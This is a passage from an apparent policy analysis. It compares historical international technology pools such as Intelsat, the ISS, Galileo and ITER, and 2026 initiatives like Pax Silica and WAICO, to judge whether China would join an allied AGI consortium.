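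Besides wanting Russian hardware, Washington feared that unpaid Russian engineers would sell their skills to countries developing missiles. In the same year, Russia agreed to stop transferring rocket-engine technology to India and to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and NASA agreed to pay it $400 million for joint work. Russia entered the regime in 1995. Of the five projects, this is the only one in which the members gave a former rival a place in the pool in exchange for export restraint. Russia asked for little in return because it was short of money and no longer treated the United States as an enemy.

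China received no such invitation. American officials had responded coolly to its interest by 2004, and it expressed interest again in 2007. Hung (2022), in *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*, reports that the European Space Agency approved the request in 2010 and that the United States rejected it the next year, when Congress passed the Wolf Amendment. The amendment, reproduced in Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011), forbids NASA to spend money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned firms unless a later law allows it. It covers only bilateral work and does not mention the station, but NASA leads the station, and China could hardly have joined without dealing with NASA. *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* (The Space Review, November 2025) describes the amendment as short of an outright ban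 but reports that it has chilled nearly all cooperation between NASA and China.

China then built its own station, Tiangong, about a fifth the size of the international one. Analysts disagree about whether exclusion caused this. An article from the Washington research centre CSIS argues that exclusion pushed China to develop parallel capabilities, and that China began work on a modular station because it could not contribute to the existing one. Hung answers that China had been following a plan for its own station since 1992. The chronology favours Hung, because China launched its first test laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011, five months after the amendment became law, which is too little time to design and build a space laboratory. Exclusion may still have affected how much China spent on the project and which partners it chose.

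The amendment was also meant as leverage. Its sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, wrote in 2013 that he wanted to limit new collaboration until China's human rights record improved. CSIS found no such improvement after eight years. Beijing probably valued NASA's cooperation far too little to change how it governs at home.

China's Tiangong space station has been fully operational since late 2022 and is now attracting partners of its own. The Straits Times' *China's Shenzhou-24 docks at space station with Pakistani national* describes the arrival of the station's first foreign astronaut, the Pakistani pilot Zeeshan Ali, in November 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *China Launches Crewed Spaceship Carrying First Pakistani Astronaut To Its Space Station* (2026), NASA plans to retire the International Space Station in early 2031, so Tiangong could for a time be the only large government station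 in orbit.

Separate systems also make it harder for the countries to help each other. In November 2025 China postponed the return of three astronauts after debris damaged their spacecraft. According to The Space Review, an American rescue was unlikely, partly because the two countries' spacecraft use different docking mechanisms. China brought the crew home in another of its own spacecraft.

### Galileo and BeiDou

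Galileo is the nearest precedent for offering a rival power second-tier membership in a technology pool. The European Union planned it as an alternative to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, and signed an agreement in October 2003 that brought China in. China promised €200 million and gained a place in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the development phase. Chinese companies also won contracts for related work. But the EU kept China out of the encrypted service reserved for governments and security forces.

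At the end of 2006 the European Union closed the Galileo Joint Undertaking and gave its tasks to an EU agency in which China had no seat. It then decided to fund the satellites publicly, which left little room for a foreign investor. Although China had paid to join the project, the members could change the terms without its consent.

By then China's own system, BeiDou, was well under way. China had started it in 1994 and launched three experimental satellites between 2000 and 2003, before signing with Europe. In April 2007 it launched the first satellite of a new generation. BeiDou offered regional service from 2012 and global service from 2020, less than four years after Galileo began its first services.

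The dispute over Galileo's terms cannot explain why China began BeiDou, and China must have been preparing the satellite it launched in April 2007 well before the Joint Undertaking closed. China may have joined Galileo to learn from it, or to have a second source of navigation signals while it built its own. Europe's treatment of China probably strengthened the case in Beijing for a global system, since the regional one would already have covered the places where Chinese forces were most likely to fight.

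China's membership of the Galileo project also did not prevent a years-long dispute with Europe over frequencies. China planned to transmit its own system's signals on frequencies that overlapped those of Galileo's encrypted service, so an army that jammed one signal would have risked jamming the other.

### ITER

Rivals founded the fusion project ITER together. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at their 1985 Geneva summit to promote international work on fusion, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European partners began designing a reactor a few years later. The United States left at the end of the 1990s and came back in 2003, the year China joined. South Korea and India followed. All seven members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, and the reactor is under construction in southern France.

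The European Union, as ITER's host, carries about 45 percent of the construction cost, and the other six members, including China, the United States, Russia and Japan, carry about 9 percent each. Members contribute mostly by manufacturing parts of the machine, which teaches their industries how to make them, and all members have access to the knowledge the project generates. New members need the unanimous consent of existing members. A member may not withdraw during the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost. That rule eases the commitment problem, because a member cannot collect the knowledge early and leave without paying its share.

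Several features of fusion made it easier for ITER's members to accept one another as equals. Governments had declassified most research on controlled fusion by the late 1950s, and scientists cooperated across the Cold War divide from then on. In 1969 a British team took its own laser to Moscow and confirmed that the Soviet reactor design, the tokamak, worked as well as its inventors claimed. ITER is also an experiment that will sell no electricity, so no member gives up a market by admitting another, and nobody expects a tokamak to provide a decisive military advantage.

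China was able to join ITER and keep its own fusion programme. It opened an advanced tokamak in Hefei in 2006, the year it signed the ITER agreement, and has since begun building a larger one. ITER's managers once hoped to start the machine in 2016, but their 2024 plan put the start of research operations in 2034. A country that relied on ITER alone would have waited a long time, so China's reasons for running its own machines include ITER's slowness as well as any distrust of its partners.

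### The Baruch Plan

During the Second World War the United States, Britain and Canada pooled their work on the atomic bomb and kept it from the Soviet Union, then their ally. Soviet spies obtained much of it anyway. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, offered to put the technology under international control. Under the Baruch Plan, a world authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license the harmless ones.

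The two sides disagreed about who would give up what first. Under the American plan, the authority would begin by surveying uranium deposits everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, and then take over mines and plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and would work out the controls in a separate step.

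Either order put one side at risk. If the Soviet Union accepted inspections first, inspectors would learn where its mines, factories and perhaps its military sites were, and it could not take that information back if the Americans then kept their bombs. If the United States gave up its bombs first, it would have no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. But the United States would still know how to make more, so its loss would be easier to reverse.

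Baruch also demanded that no member of the Security Council be able to use its veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union expected the United States to have a majority in the council and regarded the veto as its only protection there. Dean Acheson, whose committee had drafted the original American proposal, thought the demand was unnecessary and would make agreement less likely.

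At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted the plan. Soviet scientists had started their first reactor on 25 December, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, and he may never have intended to accept any plan that would have stopped it. The United States never tested this by offering to give up its own bombs first. The plan would have made the Soviet Union a junior member for an unknown number of years, with inspectors on its soil and no bomb, while the United States had the bomb and was the only country that had used it.

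### The cases compared

Five projects led to seven decisions by a rival or former rival, because Moscow and Beijing each had to respond to both Intelsat and the Space Station.

| Project and rival | Military value of joining | Terms for the rival | What the rival did | Its own project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, Soviet Union | Modest | A seat with 0.5% of the votes | Refused in 1964, joined in 1991 | Intersputnik, which stayed small |
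| Intelsat, China | Modest | Open to any ITU member | Joined in 1977 | Own satellites from 1984 |
| Space Station, Russia | Small, since Russia already had the technology | Full partner, with payment | Joined in 1993 | Merged its unfinished station into the joint one |
| Space Station, China | Larger, since China was still learning | No offer | Built its own | Tiangong, complete in 2022 |
| Galileo, China | Large | Contracts and a limited role, no encrypted service | Joined in 2003, then relied on its own | BeiDou, global from 2020 |
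| ITER, China | Very small | Same share as other non-European members | Joined in 2003 | Its own fusion machines alongside |
| Baruch Plan, Soviet Union | Decisive | A seat, with the bomb left in American hands until controls worked | Refused in 1946 | Bomb in 1949 |

### Does a pool with no military lead attract rivals?

One explanation is that rivals join when a pool gives nobody a military lead. This fits the members' admission decisions well. Between early 2003 and the autumn of 2004, China sought or explored a place in five clubs, which allows a comparison with the same applicant and period. ITER and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dealt with fusion research and civilian reactors respectively, gave it full membership. Galileo, whose signals can guide weapons, gave it a limited role. The missile regime and the Space Station, which both involved rocketry, kept it out. The clubs had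 different members, and those in the missile regime also had complaints about China's export controls, but members were less willing to admit China when entry had more military value.

Russia's place on the Space Station is also consistent with admitting partners based on what they would gain. Russia learned little about rockets that it did not already know, while American officials suspected that China would learn a good deal. Hung doubts that security was the main motive for excluding China and puts more weight on American national pride, an explanation that the public record does not rule out.

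The explanation accounts less well for the rivals' own choices. Intelsat had some military value, and in 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling China a ground station because it would improve Chinese military communications. But armed forces set up their own satellite systems, and Intelsat gave nobody a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union still refused to join, citing concerns about votes, its own satellites and the exclusion of its allies. Members may be willing to admit a rival to a pool because it lacks military value, but the rival must also find the terms acceptable.

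### Do rivals build their own when they can afford to?

A second explanation is that a rival's choice depends on whether it can build its own alternative. This fits the states that joined out of weakness. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival to Intelsat in 1964, realised that their technology was not good enough, and negotiated for the best terms they could get. China in 1977 could not yet build the kind of satellites Intelsat used. Russia in 1993 had the skills to build a station but not the money. By contrast, the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1964 and China in the 2000s had working programmes and continued them.

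This reasoning risks being circular, because any state that built its own system could evidently afford to. A fairer test uses only what outsiders could see when each state made its decision. The Soviet Union had a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in 1946, and it launched its first successful communications satellite eight months after Intelsat was founded. China had three navigation satellites in orbit when it joined Galileo, and it had already flown an astronaut when it asked to join the Space Station in 2007. The explanation predicts all of these outcomes correctly on this test.

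A power can join a pool and run its own national programme alongside it, as China did with ITER, Galileo and, after 1984, Intelsat. In these cases, only Russia gave up its own project for a place in the pool, because it could no longer pay for the project.

A rival's decision may also depend on whether the pool requires it to stop its own work. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, which did require this, and Intelsat, whose original aim of a single global system seemed to. ITER and Galileo let China keep its own programmes, and it joined both. The exception is the Soviet Union after 1973, which stayed out of Intelsat for 18 more years although the new agreements allowed for separate systems. An allied AGI consortium that required China to close its frontier programme in return for second-tier membership would be setting the kind of condition the Soviet Union refused, and China would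 lose little by refusing it.

### How far the cases can carry a conclusion

Five cases cannot separate these explanations properly. Three yes-or-no factors (military value, the rival's means, and whether the pool demands that the rival stop) give eight possible combinations, and the seven decisions leave several without an example. Pools with high military value also tend to be the ones whose members demand that others stop. The decisions are not independent either, since China made four of them and Moscow three, and the United States led or proposed three of the five projects. The last explanation was drawn from the same cases it seems to fit, so it needs testing on others.

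Political relations alone could explain much of the pattern. The rivals mostly joined during thaws, as China did in 1977, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Russia in 1993. The Space Review quotes Dean Cheng, a specialist on China's space programme, on the joint American and Soviet flight of 1975: "Apollo-Soyuz was a product of détente." If he is right, cooperation on technology follows better relations and does little to produce them. But the Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat in 1964, a year after signing a test ban treaty with the United States, so a thaw was not always enough. Relations also seem to matter less once partners depend on one another. Russia stayed in the International Space Station partnership after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and China, Russia and the United States all remained members of ITER.

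Cases outside the five also don't fit a simple rule. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954, did open research with no military purpose, yet the Soviet Union and its allies founded their own laboratory at Dubna two years later. After the US Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets in 1946, Britain, a founding partner in the wartime bomb project, built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. So even an ally may build alone if the leader can withdraw access.

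The cases support three modest conclusions better than any general law. No rival power that could continue an existing programme gave it up in return for membership. Exclusion did not stop a determined rival in any of the cases, though it may have slowed some. A rival with a small share of the votes had no reason to treat the pool as its own.

### Where AGI differs

Intelsat's members could lease channels to the Soviet Union without revealing how to build the satellites. Access to an AI model reveals more, because a customer can distil the model into one of its own. A consortium that let China use its system would therefore have to expect China to gain some of its capability, even if the consortium never shared the weights.

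AGI's military and civilian uses would also be hard to separate. Armed forces had their own satellites, which let Intelsat remain commercial, and Galileo could encrypt one signal and leave the others open. The same AGI model could write trade forecasts and plan cyberattacks, so members would have to control its uses request by request, and a Chinese government customer would have strong reason to disguise its purpose. Forethought concedes that AGI's greater military importance makes the Intelsat pattern harder to apply, and therefore suggests limiting membership.

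The atomic bomb is closer to AGI in military importance, but controls on it would have been easier to verify. Inspectors in 1946 could in principle have surveyed uranium mines and enrichment plants, which are large and hard to move. Frontier training also needs large sites full of chips, which might be inspected in a similar way, but a state that promised to delete a finished model could keep a copy of its weights on a few disks. That makes the argument about who gives up what first harder to settle than it was for Baruch and Gromyko.

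Rivals in the earlier cases usually started years behind and moved slowly. Intersputnik took more than four years from proposal to signature, BeiDou took 26 years from its start to global service, and Tiangong took 30 years from approval to completion. Only the Soviet bomb came quickly, in four years, with full state backing and stolen designs. An AGI race would more likely resemble the Soviet case. Chinese companies already had models close to the American ones in 2026, so China would enter the race with its own programme running, as it had with navigation satellites.

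## What an allied AI bloc offers and denies China in 2026

No allied AGI consortium exists, so the best guide to the terms one might offer China is what the United States and its partners shared and withheld in 2026. That year Washington enlarged a coalition meant to make its members less dependent on a few suppliers, and tightened the rules that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. China founded its own AI organisation. The two governments agreed to a direct dialogue about AI, which gave Beijing a way to deal with Washington without joining a consortium.

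Supporters of an allied lead need the bloc's offer to be worth more to China than what it can do without the offer. Evidence that China lacks something only the allies can supply strengthens their case. The sceptics' case is stronger where China already has a substitute or the members would refuse to supply what it lacks.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition for AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips, factories and data centres. The US State Department launched it at a summit in Washington in December 2025. Sources differ on its founding members. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, but *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists seven signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and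 South Korea. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, names the same seven and calls the declaration non-binding.

The coalition grew quickly. India became the tenth signatory on 20 February 2026, after Qatar and the UAE, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). Ten more joined at a summit in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union, Panama and Kazakhstan. The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* puts the total after the summit at 24, while *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives 25 by August. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has endorsed the coalition without signing, and Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* calls Taiwan a "participating non-signatory".

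The signatories encourage cooperation on many layers of the AI supply chain, including frontier models, and promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. But they do not commit to training a model together, sharing weights or paying into a common budget. The sums under discussion are also small. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, whereas a single large AI data centre costs billions. Some of the most important cooperation is between pairs of governments. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who launched Pax Silica, pointed to a separate partnership with the UAE to speed up AI.

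### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten of the signatories (the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE) went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints with a State Department note. They agreed to work together to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports and communications networks, and sensitive technology, which includes software, materials and knowledge as well as goods. A technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" who acquired it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories.

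The signatories also plan five working groups, on regulation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and the security of AI itself. Participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. The Tribune, citing the Financial Times, adds that the signatories want a joint list of technologies that need more protection. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

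The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime each use a joint list that member governments enforce through their own laws. Pax Silica has therefore moved closer to a supplier regime than to a capability-pooling club. But its members restrict technology for a different reason. The nuclear suppliers feared that third countries would build weapons, so they wanted every exporter inside, including the Soviet Union. The San Francisco signatories fear that a hostile power will acquire their technology. They do not name China, but the next day Washington issued a chip rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

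The closer parallel is CoCom, the Cold War committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members had no reason to admit the Soviet Union, because it was the buyer they meant to refuse. China is in the same position when it buys chips. But it also sells refined minerals, and in that role it resembles an outside exporter that a supplier regime would want as a member. Pax Silica's members have so far tried to reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals by developing other sources, which takes years.

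This supports the sceptics' prediction that members will not want their main rival inside. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to a joint AGI project, since Pax Silica does not offer anyone a share in one.

### Beijing's position and WAICO

American officials said at the 2025 launch of Pax Silica that it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. Beijing disagreed. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration the day after it was signed, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI a shared asset of humanity and said that countries should not divide along ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). She said all parties should develop and govern AI together.

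Her remarks are weak evidence that China wants to enter an allied project, because a government would object to a bloc aimed at it whether or not it hoped to join. The principle that everyone should take part matches China's older demand that all countries help write export control rules. But the principle could commit Beijing to very little, because it does not specify who would share models, chips or votes.

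China's own organisation is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as Gokce (2026) reported for Turkey's Anadolu Agency. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, so WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. Its members aim to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance and to keep the technology safe, fair and beneficial, but their aims do not include building a model together.

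China proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began, so WAICO cannot have started as a response to it. China may have been responding to American chip controls, which date from 2022, or seeking leadership among developing countries. Pax Silica may still have given China more reason to complete the agreement and recruit members, but China would probably have wanted founding members anyway, so the timing does not show whether it did.

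Some sceptics expect an allied project to produce a rival bloc as well as a rival programme. WAICO is only weak evidence for this. It gives China partners in diplomacy, and perhaps in markets and standards, but apart from China none of the five founders named above is a leading producer of advanced chips or frontier models. China's frontier programme still depends on its own companies and state. In this way WAICO resembles Intersputnik, in which only the Soviet Union had rockets and satellites. WAICO's members may need the organisation for technology even less than Intersputnik's did, because Chinese developers already publish many models that anyone can download.

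### Kazakhstan and the letter

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June, the first Central Asian state to do so, and became a founding member of WAICO in July. Both sides had reason to want it because it has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, calls it the only country known to have joined both groups and recounts a Reuters report that this alarmed officials in Washington.

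Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. Signing it expresses a shared vision with the United States but commits a country less than joining Pax Silica does. In the draft, the department urges the countries to choose deliberately and writes that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft does not mention China by name. It was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. The State Department declined to comment.

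The letter is therefore evidence of what some American officials wanted in August, not of a rule that partners had accepted. It suggests that those officials doubted the benefits of Pax Silica would keep its members loyal. Under the entente strategy, democracies use such benefits to win countries over until their adversaries are isolated, yet 29 states signed with China seven months after Pax Silica began. Supporters of the strategy can answer that the states that matter most for making chips, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, had joined the American side. China was much more isolated in the chip trade than in diplomacy.

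Requiring countries to choose a side also makes joining less attractive to those in Kazakhstan's position. A state that exports minerals can earn more by selling to both sides than to one. It would stop selling to one side only if the other offered something valuable and dependable in return, such as priority access to chips.

Singapore's experience shows how uncertain that reward can be. It helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. One day later, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments of those chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Singaporean firms therefore need licences that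 their American competitors do not. Washington had a plausible reason, since chips in Singapore could serve Chinese customers, but partners could reasonably conclude that the United States puts its own control of the technology first. The 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models gives them another reason for caution.

If a founding partner needs a licence, China could expect to face at least as many conditions as a former rival in the second tier. This counts against the supporters' hope that a good offer would bring China in, because the offer's value depends on whether China believes the members will honour it.

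### What joining would add

For each thing China could want from an allied project, the useful comparison is between what members might provide and what China can get without them.

| What China might want | What an allied project could provide | What China has without it | Which view this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models | Early use of the members' model | Its own models, somewhat behind | Sceptics, unless the gap grows |
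| More computing power | Advanced chips, or time on computers that have them | Domestic chips and some American ones | Supporters on China's interest, sceptics on the members' consent |
| A say over the most powerful AI | Votes, if the members gave it real ones | Control of its own systems, WAICO and talks with Washington | Sceptics |
| Protection from a hostile use of AI | A promise, if China could check it | Nuclear weapons, its own AI and leverage over minerals | Sceptics, unless AI weakens nuclear deterrence |

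### The gap in models

Analysts often state the gap between Chinese and American models in months, counted from when an American model first reached a given level on a test to when a Chinese model matched it. This measure is easy to understand, but it covers only models that outsiders can test, and both American and Chinese companies may have stronger ones they have not released. Test scores also don't measure how many people or companies a developer can serve, which depends on chips.

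By 2026 Chinese developers had narrowed the gap despite American restrictions, which limits how much they would gain from access to the consortium's models. If China is eight months behind and the members let it use each new model six months after they do, joining would bring its access forward by only two months. A delay of eight months or more would bring no gain. To make the offer attractive, the members would have to share almost at once, and so give up the lead they formed the consortium to gain. A small gap therefore supports sceptics who doubt that a consortium would draw China in.

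Faster progress could change this even if China's lag in months stays the same. Suppose the best models double in ability, on some measure, every four months. An eight-month lag then leaves China with a quarter of the leader's ability. If the doubling takes two months, the same lag leaves it with a sixteenth. Amodei, the leading advocate of an allied lead, thought that progress had sped up sharply in 2026. If he is right and the trend continues, supporters of an allied lead could expect China to find its position less tolerable even if its developers fall no further behind in months.

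The overall gap in AI ability is a poor guide to how much China would concede for protection, because China would worry about some capabilities more than others. If one capability, such as finding flaws in an opponent's military networks, gave a decisive advantage, being a few months behind could matter greatly. Having a model that is slightly worse at medicine or translation would alarm China much less.

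### Access to chips

Chips are a more promising part of an allied offer than access to models, because they would keep much of their value after a delay that made model access worthless. Amodei estimates that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. President Trump suggested in November 2026 that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If Chinese factories were five years behind the leaders, a chip that arrived after three years would still be about two years ahead of what they could make.

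Chips are the benefit China lacks most, but the members have the most reason to refuse it because chips would also strengthen China's own programme. China would keep any chips it received even if it later left the bloc. So if the members ask China to close its programme, they can safely provide only computing power whose use they control.

China has also shown that it will make sacrifices to avoid dependence, as when it passed up Nvidia's H200 chips. The November rule makes that decision look more sensible from Beijing's side, since it shows how quickly Washington can close a channel. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

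Supporters of an allied lead can point out that the rule worsened China's position outside the bloc, as their strategy requires. Beijing first protested and threatened retaliation, as the sceptics would expect. But this is not a full test of the strategy, because Washington named no terms for lifting the restrictions, whereas in the 1990s it had named its terms for nuclear trade.

Chinese leaders also had reason to think they could get chips by waiting. HeadTopics reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Xi's team should negotiate with the friendlier parts of the administration. If China hopes to win better terms from a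 divided administration, it has less reason to accept a junior place in an alliance.

### What China can withhold

China refines most of the world's rare earths and dominates the supply of other materials the chip industry depends on, such as gallium and germanium. Ores are fairly widespread, but refineries are expensive, often polluting and slow to build. A country with its own deposits may therefore still depend on China to refine them.

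Beijing has used this position repeatedly. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. The Straits Times noted during the Shenzhen summit that the suspension would expire later in November. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reported that rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

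These minerals give China some of the bargaining power over an allied AI project that an outside exporter has over a supplier regime, because the project needs chips and chipmakers need the minerals. Members who wanted a secure supply would gain something from admitting China, and China would have something to trade besides its own programme.

China's leverage over minerals also makes it easier for Beijing to stay out. It can offer minerals in return for looser chip controls without accepting inspectors or giving up its frontier training. That leverage may shrink as Pax Silica's members find other suppliers. India, for example, brought refining capacity into the coalition, and The Tribune reports that Washington set aside $10 million for minerals recycling in India and Southeast Asia, though that is too little to replace Chinese refining soon. If the larger effort works, China would do better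 to bargain early and members to wait. A consortium that planned to make its offer only after it had built a lead would then face a Chinese government with less leverage but years of reasons to distrust it.

### Dealing directly with Washington

China's outside option includes an agreement with the United States itself. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to future systems. The leaders also agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump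 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents. Bessent also said the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

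When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xi wanted the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting did not mention chips.

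This cooperation is modest. An alert channel can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, and shared testing methods can help both sides find dangerous behaviour, but neither would show whether the other side was secretly training a more powerful model. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by HeadTopics, thought Beijing aimed to keep talking and drag things out. If so, China gains time for its own programme, and the talks don't suggest that it would accept limits. Alternatively, both governments may have chosen the easiest subjects first. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made this argument about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, saying that it was simpler than AI and export controls and that early results could build trust.

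China had its own reason to discuss accidents, and Xi's stated concern about human control can be explained without an American lead. This weakens the argument, which supporters of an allied lead could make, that American pressure brought China to the table. The dialogue began while Washington was restricting chips and continued after it tightened the restrictions. The restrictions therefore did not prevent safety talks, contrary to the sceptics' strongest fears, but they also produced no visible Chinese restraint.

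The dialogue gives more support to the sceptics' point about China's alternatives. China can discuss testing and accidents with the leading AI power as an equal, while keeping its models, minerals and freedom to train. Joining a consortium as a second-tier member would mean giving up much more. China faced a similar choice in 1995, when Washington offered it the same reward for joining either of two nuclear export clubs. It chose the less demanding one, the Zangger Committee, and joined in 1997.

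A bilateral route also has a disadvantage for America's partners. Japan, Britain and South Korea have signed both of Pax Silica's declarations, but they have no seat in a dialogue between Washington and Beijing. If the two powers agreed on training limits there, the partners might have to accept rules they did not help write. They would then have more reason to want votes in a consortium, though Washington would have less reason to grant them.

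Officials expected the next meeting to be at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce ran until 10 January 2027. The two governments were therefore likely to discuss chips and minerals well before anyone could offer China a place in an allied AGI project.

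## Designs that could give a rival a reason to join

The terms Washington offered its own partners in 2026 would give China little reason to join an allied AGI project. Researchers have proposed other designs, some of which would offer an outsider votes, chips or a limit on everyone's training. The table lists five tests for judging these designs and shows how the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) met them in 2004, when China chose to join.

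| Test | Question | The NSG in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could China stop decisions that harm it? | Yes, any member could block consensus |
| Access | Would China gain something it could not easily get alone? | Partly, through easier trade that nobody guaranteed |
| Shared limits | Do the members accept the limits too? | Yes, all accepted the same guidelines |
| Durability | Could the members take back what they promised? | They could refuse licences, but could not change the rules without China |
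| Acceptance | Would the present members agree to let China in? | Yes |

### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most concrete plan for an allied project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. He models the project on Intelsat, the American-led satellite consortium. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill expects many of these specifics to be wrong. He wants the project to have a decisive lead so that it can slow down when the work becomes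 dangerous.

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding members because he presumes the United States would not accept it as one. He also leaves out Taiwan, to make China more likely to join later. The draft invites both to join as non-founding members, with Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

| China's position | What it would have to do | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Invest, and train models above a threshold of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations only with the project's approval and oversight | A share of profits, votes, the right to buy frontier chips, and everything in the next row |
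| Non-member in good standing | Stay below the threshold unless it has permission, and make no cyberattacks on members | Some profits, paid use of models the project opens up, trade in AI products, a promise to respect its sovereignty |
| Not in good standing | Nothing | Exclusion from AI-related trade |

This gives the rival more reason to join than the second tier in the earlier worked example, where it refused because access worth 3 did not make up for closing a programme worth 7. Here a rival that refuses is also excluded from AI-related trade, so it would do better to accept if it would lose more than 4 from the exclusion. But the exclusion would hurt the members too, since China could respond by withholding refined minerals, and Chinese developers have their own models to sell.

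China would probably value the right to buy frontier chips more than any other benefit, and the draft reserves that right for members. A Chinese member could in principle use the chips for large training runs. However, the draft does not list approval of a member's training as a major decision, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold by itself.

The founders would also give up frontier training outside the project, so the limit formally binds everyone. In practice, they would move their work into a larger joint programme that they control, while China would wind down its own work and fall further behind. Forethought lists as one drawback of an allied project that it is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, which could lead to racing or conflict.

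### What China's votes would be worth

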